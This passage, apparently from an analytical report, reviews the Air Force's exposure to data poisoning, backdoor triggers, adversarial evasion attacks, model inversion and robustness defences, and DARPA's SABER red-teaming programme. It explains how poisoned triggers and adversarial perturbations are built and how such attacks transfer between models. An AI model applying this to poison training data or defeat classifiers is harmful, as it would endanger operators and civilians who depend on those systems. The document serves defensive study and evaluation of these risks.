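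The finding means the Air Force could miss a backdoor if it tests new data only in isolation. A team might train a trial model on a new batch of field images, find nothing wrong and add the batch to its archive, which could then supply the contrast that activates the backdoor. Testers therefore have to examine the model trained on the final mixture.

The German answers did disappear when the researchers deleted the trigger names from all the examples. They suggest standardising features that identify a source before mixing data from different places. That might remove a text overlay from one type of camera, but not an object that the enemy has put in the scene.

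### From language models to sensors

Work on backdoors in image models predates the language-model results. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reported success rates above 90% with a small number of poisoned samples. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) is a theoretical analysis of attacks that use a single poisoned example.

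Triggers can also be physical objects. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports that such triggers were highly effective in face recognition, with similar results in a small test on object recognition. When the trigger was a black earring, the attack became less successful as the earring moved off the face. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) write in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* that physical triggers differ enough from digital patterns to resist every defence designed for those patterns.

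Air Force cameras therefore face the same general danger, but the figure of 250 doesn't apply to them. A vehicle detector may learn from thousands of labelled images instead of billions of words, and its trigger has to remain recognisable at different distances and angles. Radar and infrared models need separate experiments.

### How the Air Force manages its data

In *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems*, the chapter on organisational change in the National Academies' 2023 report, the committee says that with few exceptions the Air Force does not treat data as a "first-class citizen". The committee means that the service does not track, curate or protect its data well enough, or store it in formats that developers and testers can readily use. The service also had no policies for building data pipelines, which carry data from collection to training, and lacked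 the simulators and computing power to support advanced AI. The committee gives no count of datasets or failures to support this judgement.

In a table in the chapter on testing methods, the National Academies committee credits the Pentagon and the Air Force with large investments in promoting data as a "first-class citizen", but adds that they lack rigour and tools for creating, tracking and improving datasets. Both statements can be true if the investments made data easier to find but left the contents of each dataset unrecorded.

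If investigators discover a dishonest labeller after an attack, they need those records to trace which images that person handled and which models were trained on them. Without the records, they would have to distrust every image and model.

To support retraining, aircraft must record sensor data in a usable form and send it back to a training centre. The committee says the Air Force must write this into its requirements for aircraft and sensors. Some self-driving cars reduce the amount of data by saving it mainly when the AI and the driver disagree.

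Recommendation 4-5 is that the Air Force update its data strategy and adopt an implementation plan with metrics. The plan should cover computing and storage, wider collection and curation, data simulators, and methods adapted from industry. None of these items mentions poisoning, although the surrounding text includes a call for policies to track and protect data. Wider collection without better tracking would give an enemy more places to interfere. An official from the Pentagon's operational test office raised the possibility of a "war reserve" of training data, from which developers could rebuild models after an attack. The reserve would help only if it was clean and reasonably current.

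There is little public evidence that the Air Force has since fixed these problems. The Pentagon's 2024 manual gave testers access to training data, but this helps only where records exist. *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force Test Pilot School has run its first course on testing AI, with Stanford University. In AFA's *Accelerating Decision Superiority*, a panel with Air Force officials, the moderator noted the department's assertion that data and AI will be critical to future decisions. None of this shows that the service now tracks its datasets properly.

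### Sound and complete data

The National Academies committee draws two questions about training data from its discussion of NVIDIA's work on self-driving cars. The first is whether each sample is sound, meaning that it is a valid member of the model's input space. The second is whether the dataset is complete, meaning that the developers have identified every sample that could affect safety.

Developers can check soundness by, for example, replaying recorded data or comparing labels with the true state of the scene. The committee writes that demonstrating soundness remains a significant challenge, but it probably means completeness, because it describes methods for finding scenarios that developers have missed. Checking soundness and completeness doesn't fully deal with poisoning, because a photograph of a disguised launcher is a valid image and a developer can't list a trigger that only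 the enemy knows.

Accurate data can also become wrong with age. After a US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). US forces used Palantir's Maven system for targeting in the war. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). No public evidence has shown a model failure or an attack on the data.

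### Synthetic data

In Recommendation 6-3, the National Academies committee asks the Air Force only to assess what data generators can do for testing. The committee expects them to produce unusual test cases and to explore many conditions quickly. It mentions a prototype that combines several data sources to predict what weather radar would show in places without coverage.

A generator draws samples from its estimate of the distribution behind its training data, so it tends to produce typical cases, but testers often need rare ones. If a certain decoy appears in 10 of a million real images, a generator may never produce it, no matter how many images the testers request. The committee wants the Air Force to test the generators themselves, because their output can look valid and still be wrong.

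Synthetic data also moves the poisoning problem to an earlier stage. An enemy can't stage a scene in front of a simulated camera, but could tamper with the real images used to train the image generator. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* treats backdoors in image generators as a threat to synthetic-data pipelines.

### What zero trust can and cannot protect

Zero trust is a security approach that verifies the identity and access rights of every user, device and data flow, wherever it is on the network. When the committee wrote its report, the Pentagon was applying its zero trust strategy only to enterprise systems. In Recommendation 5-2, the committee asks the Air Force to extend the strategy to all AI-enabled systems.

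The National Academies committee claims that zero trust, properly implemented, covers "much, if not all, of the AI attack surface". "Much" is reasonable, because an intruder would find it harder to replace training files or read the test set, and audit logs would help investigators trace changes. Separate network segments would stop an attack on one system from spreading to others.

"If not all" is wrong. The committee's own chapter says that an enemy can use camouflage and deception "even with strong cyber defenses in place", and that open training data may lie outside the zero trust boundary. Authentication establishes which camera took a picture and can help show that nobody altered the file, but it doesn't establish that an apparent truck in the picture is real. An authorised labeller who works for the enemy would also pass the identity checks, although narrow permissions would limit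 the damage.

### Retraining on field data

The committee acknowledges that security and fast updates conflict. Keeping training data apart from operational networks makes poisoning harder but slows retraining on recent images. Retraining on those images keeps the model up to date with new weather, terrain and equipment, but it also gives the enemy a chance to skew the model to their advantage. The committee calls this an "inherent trade-off" and does not estimate the size of either the risk or the benefit.

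Time pressure makes the choice harder. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a suggestion that specially qualified people in operational units might test updates in wartime, because there would be no time to send everything to a central facility. Such a unit could compare the retrained model with the old one on a protected set of older images and reject the update if it did worse. But the older images contain neither the new conditions that made retraining necessary nor a trigger that the enemy introduced last week. The unit would be better protected if it held new images back from training until another sensor or a human source had confirmed what they show, but it would have to run an outdated model in the meantime.

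## Attacks on deployed models and research into robustness

An attacker can target a finished model without tampering with its training data. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, or an object in front of the camera, so that the model produces a wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

### How an evasion attack works

The attacker searches for a change d to the input x that raises the model's error as much as possible, while no part of the change exceeds a limit e:

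maximise L(f(x + d), y), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every i

Here f is the model, y is the correct label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A small e keeps the change so slight that a person would still give the image the same label. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

A linear model shows how tiny changes add up. Suppose it multiplies 1,000 inputs by weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and answers "truck" if the sum is above zero. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the sum will reduce it by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, which is 1. A truck with a sum of 0.8 drops to −0.2, and the model misses it. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, typically changing the sum by only about 0.03. Testers who add random noise to images may therefore find nothing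 wrong with a model that an attacker could easily fool.

### The stop-sign experiment

The National Academies committee attributes the misread stop sign to "noise", but the experiment it cites used stickers on a real sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) wanted a pattern that would fool the classifier from many distances and angles, so they optimised it over many photographs and simulated variations of the sign. They also confined the pattern to the sign's surface, favoured colours a printer can reproduce, and shaped the stickers to look like graffiti.

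In the laboratory, the classifier misclassified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every image, taken from 5 to 40 feet away. When the researchers filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It classified an unaltered stop sign correctly every time.

The attackers had built the classifier themselves, had full access to it, and cropped each image by hand, all of which made the attack easier. When they cropped the images more loosely at random, the classifier chose the intended wrong sign only 70% of the time on average, but it still gave some wrong answer 90% of the time. Its confidence in the speed limit sign ranged from 37% to 79% in the laboratory, so a confidence threshold might have caught some of the errors.

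A real car must also first find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the object detectors of the time resisted the attack, but Eykholt and colleagues wrote that an improved version of their method could fool detectors too. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead of altering the object. An enemy would find it much harder to reach an aircraft's camera than to paint a truck.

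### Model inversion

In a model inversion attack, the attacker sends a model many inputs and uses the outputs to reconstruct its training data. The National Academies committee writes that this works even with limited access to the model. For example, someone who captured a drone might find out which vehicles its detector had been trained to recognise and choose a disguise accordingly.

One defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence on the model. The committee also wants research into data sanitisation, which removes sensitive details before training. With current methods, making data less likely to leak sensitive information also makes it less useful for training. For example, blurring the background of aerial photographs might hide where an aircraft had flown, but could also remove context that helps the detector.

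### Whether attackers need access to the model

In Finding 5-1, the committee states that existing research considers attacks that need "unimpeded access to an underlying AI model". It judges such attacks unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with ordinary protections. The committee cites no evidence for this judgment, and later in the same chapter it gives two reasons to doubt it. Attacks can transfer, meaning an adversarial example built for one model often fools another. An enemy can also deceive sensors with physical objects, without access to the model.

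The finding also describes the research too narrowly. Eykholt and colleagues, whom the committee cites, mentioned earlier work on attacking models without access to them. In their own experiment, they used the model's weights to design the stickers, but then needed access only to the sign to carry out the attack. An enemy could design the attack on a substitute, such as a public model trained on similar images. The researchers left open how well their method would work that way.

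Bruce Draper of DARPA made the best case for the finding at the committee's 2022 workshop. According to the National Academies proceedings, Draper said it was easier to attack a network than an AI, so defenders should concentrate on the network. Physical attacks were harder to launch than changes to the digital signal, and easier to defend against. Several sensors are harder to fool than one, since a painted pattern that confuses a camera may not affect radar. An enemy with limited time may well prefer an ordinary cyberattack or decoy.

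But if networks are the easier target, network security is a weak reason to assume that nobody will reach the model. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's most difficult cyber range, a practice network for hacking. A practice range is not an Air Force network, but the result makes a breach harder to dismiss as unlikely than it was in 2023.

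DARPA's *SABER*, a web page about a red-teaming programme that the agency launched in 2025, supports part of Finding 5-1. DARPA says that researchers had tested attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and that nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings. It concludes that the risks "remain largely unknown", which is sounder than the committee's conclusion because a lack of field trials doesn't show that the attacks would fail.

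### The price of robustness

In Finding 5-2, the National Academies committee criticises the research on defences. It says that benchmark datasets are inadequate for simulating operational attacks, that more robust models often seem to perform worse, and that defences designed for known attacks do not stop new ones.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that robustness can lower a classifier's accuracy even with unlimited training data. In their example, a classifier must distinguish two classes, +1 and −1. One reliable feature matches the class 95% of the time, and small changes cannot reverse it. Many weak features are each mostly noise, with a slight lean towards the correct class.

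Each of 10,000 weak features might average +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A single one is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it points to the correct class about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each feature by 0.06 moves the average from +0.03 to −0.03, making a classifier that relies on it wrong about 99.9% of the time.

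Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this data has at most 19% accuracy under the attack. The reliable feature points to the wrong class in 5% of cases. To keep its total errors to 1%, the classifier can get at most a fifth of those cases wrong, so it must usually rely on the weak features when they conflict with the reliable one. The attacker reverses the weak features of a normal example, which makes it look like a misleading case from the other class. The classifier then gets at most a fifth of the normal 95% right, or 19% of all examples. A classifier that used only the reliable feature would have 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

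The example also suggests why attacks transfer from one model to another. Models trained in the ordinary way on this data all learn to use the same weak features, so an attacker can reverse them without seeing the model.

Other researchers dispute how far this applies to real images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples, and the objection has some force because even an ideal observer would usually choose the other class after the attack. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, since images of different classes are rarely close together in the test sets. If so, better training methods could give both accuracy and robustness.

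Well-separated classes in benchmark images offer the Air Force little reassurance. Decoys are meant to look like the real thing, and at low resolution a covered launcher and a covered truck may differ by a few pixels. The Air Force would have to measure the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on its own data.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training procedure:

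minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over |dᵢ| ≤ e of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights. At each step of adversarial training, the computer looks for the most harmful change to each training example, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples. In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, ordinary training gives a linear classifier more than 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs but less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives it 95% in both cases.

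Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on real images. Adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered images when they used few training examples, most clearly for handwritten digits, but lowered it when they used the full datasets. The method might therefore reduce accuracy less where the Air Force has few images of a target, although the benefit was weaker on more complex pictures.

The search makes training slower. Randomised smoothing instead adds computation each time the model is used. It makes many randomly altered copies of each input, classifies them all and combines the answers. This slows the model, which matters on an aircraft with limited computing power.

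According to the National Academies proceedings, Draper told the workshop that both methods need a known threat model, meaning an assumption about what the attacker can change. Training against small pixel changes offers little protection if the enemy throws a net over the vehicle. May Casterline, the committee's co-chair, compared retraining models against each new attack to a game of cat and mouse and wondered whether it was the right approach.

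The National Academies committee adds that too much adversarial training might let an enemy use model inversion to learn which attacks the developers had prepared for. It cites no experiment on this.

### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change of a stated kind can alter a model's answer, so defenders don't need to guess which pattern an attacker will choose. The committee's example is *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), in which four MIT researchers, Salman, Jain and colleagues, defended image classifiers against patches. A patch is any change to the pixels inside one small, connected area.

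Their method classifies an image many times, each time from a single vertical strip with the rest of the image hidden. Each classification counts as one vote, and the class with the most votes wins. If the strips are b pixels wide, a square patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + b − 1 of them. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, and strips 37 pixels wide, the maximum is 68 strips.

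At worst, each of those strips switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winner leads by more than 136 votes out of 224, no pattern in the patch can change the result.

Salman and colleagues used vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small tiles and can skip the hidden ones. The table gives their results on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model is guaranteed to classify correctly even if a patch covers 2% of the image.

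| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer without the defence | 81.8% | No guarantee | 0.95 |
| Defended, 37-pixel strips | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| Defended, fewer and narrower strips | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |
| PatchGuard, an earlier defence | 55.1% | 26.0% | 3.05 |

The new defence was a clear advance on PatchGuard, but it still reduced ordinary accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. For more than 60% of images, it could not guarantee a correct answer, though an attack would not necessarily succeed on them. The National Academies committee quotes the paper's abstract but changes "We demonstrate" to "The committee demonstrates", wrongly attributing the result to itself.

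The guarantee covers one patch up to the stated size, but not two separate patches, a fully repainted vehicle, fog, or a backdoor planted in training. The size limit is a serious restriction for the Air Force. A patch that covers a fifth of a truck takes up 2% of the picture if the truck fills a tenth of it, but about 20% if the software crops tightly around the truck.

A certificate also shows only that the answer is stable. If a detector was not trained on a new type of launcher and classifies every strip of the image as "truck", the wrong answer can still be validly certified.

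### The research the committee asked for

In Recommendation 5-1, the committee asks the Air Force to fund research that measures the trade-off between resistance to attack and performance under operational conditions. The research should cover new attacks as well as known ones and explore ways to keep systems working under attack, up to and including direct human intervention.

The committee proposes two scenarios for red teams. In one, the enemy never breaks into a network and relies on camouflage, concealment and denial to influence training or fool the finished model. In the other, the enemy tries to break in first and then uses various attacks on the AI. Defenders would work with the red teams to detect and limit the attacks.

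The committee also suggests "battle reserve" models but does not explain them. They are probably models kept out of use until a war so that the enemy cannot study them beforehand. They would help less if they were trained on the same images as the models in daily use, because attacks developed against those models could also work on the reserves.

In Recommendation 4-4, the National Academies committee calls for a lasting red-team activity and for tests against the threats it uncovers. The committee compares the red teams with "red air", the pilots who play the enemy in Air Force exercises. It wants the red teams to be independent but part of the testing organisation, under the senior official in charge of AI testing. That should help turn successful attacks into standard tests, but the same official would supervise the people who expose gaps in the tests.

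Finding 5-3 is that the effect of attacks on people working with AI is not well understood. A person might notice a model's mistake, or might trust the model and repeat the mistake. The stickers on the stop sign were designed to look like graffiti so that people would ignore them. According to the National Academies proceedings, Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University told the workshop that she knew of no way to predict how well a human-AI team would perform without watching it work. Red-team exercises would therefore have to include real operators.

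### SABER

DARPA's SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) programme comes closest to what the committee requested. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (March 2025) announced it as a 24-month effort to build a model red team and test AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones in battlefield settings.

Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, manages the SABER programme. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) told prospective contractors that no one was red-teaming AI in operational conditions. He said that no organisation in the Department of Defense had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams, and that the department had no test ground for them. Bastian had reason to stress this gap because he was presenting a programme meant to fill it. Still, his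 statement suggests that 18 months after the committee's report, the Air Force had not built the kind of team the committee wanted.

Bastian's plan has two exercises of nine months, each with four experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle by confusing its perception. In the second, it tries to make a drone with rotors fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The team can combine physical objects, attacks on the AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. DARPA scores its effectiveness as:

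R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. The target is for R to be 40% higher in the last experiment of each exercise than in the first.

The team could reach that target without doing any more damage. With equal weights, P = 0.5 and T = C = 0.8 give an R of about 1.43. If the team cuts T and C to 0.5 and the vehicle still runs at half speed, R rises 40% to 2. A reader would need to see P separately to judge how dangerous the attacks are.

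DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the agency will vary the red team's access to the target, from full knowledge of the model to very little. This could test the committee's Finding 5-1 properly for the first time. The red team also has to deal with several sensors at once, which Draper recommended as a defence. Its score depends partly on whether it degrades a human supervisor's decisions, which addresses Finding 5-3.

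SABER contributes much less to Recommendation 5-1. DARPA excludes work on defences from the programme, although the red team will share its findings with the operators of the target systems. SABER will therefore not measure how much accuracy is lost when a model is made more robust. It also does not cover language models.

DARPA's public documents on SABER contain plans but no results. Proposals were due in May 2025, so a 24-month programme would run until at least mid-2027. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so outsiders may never learn which attacks worked.
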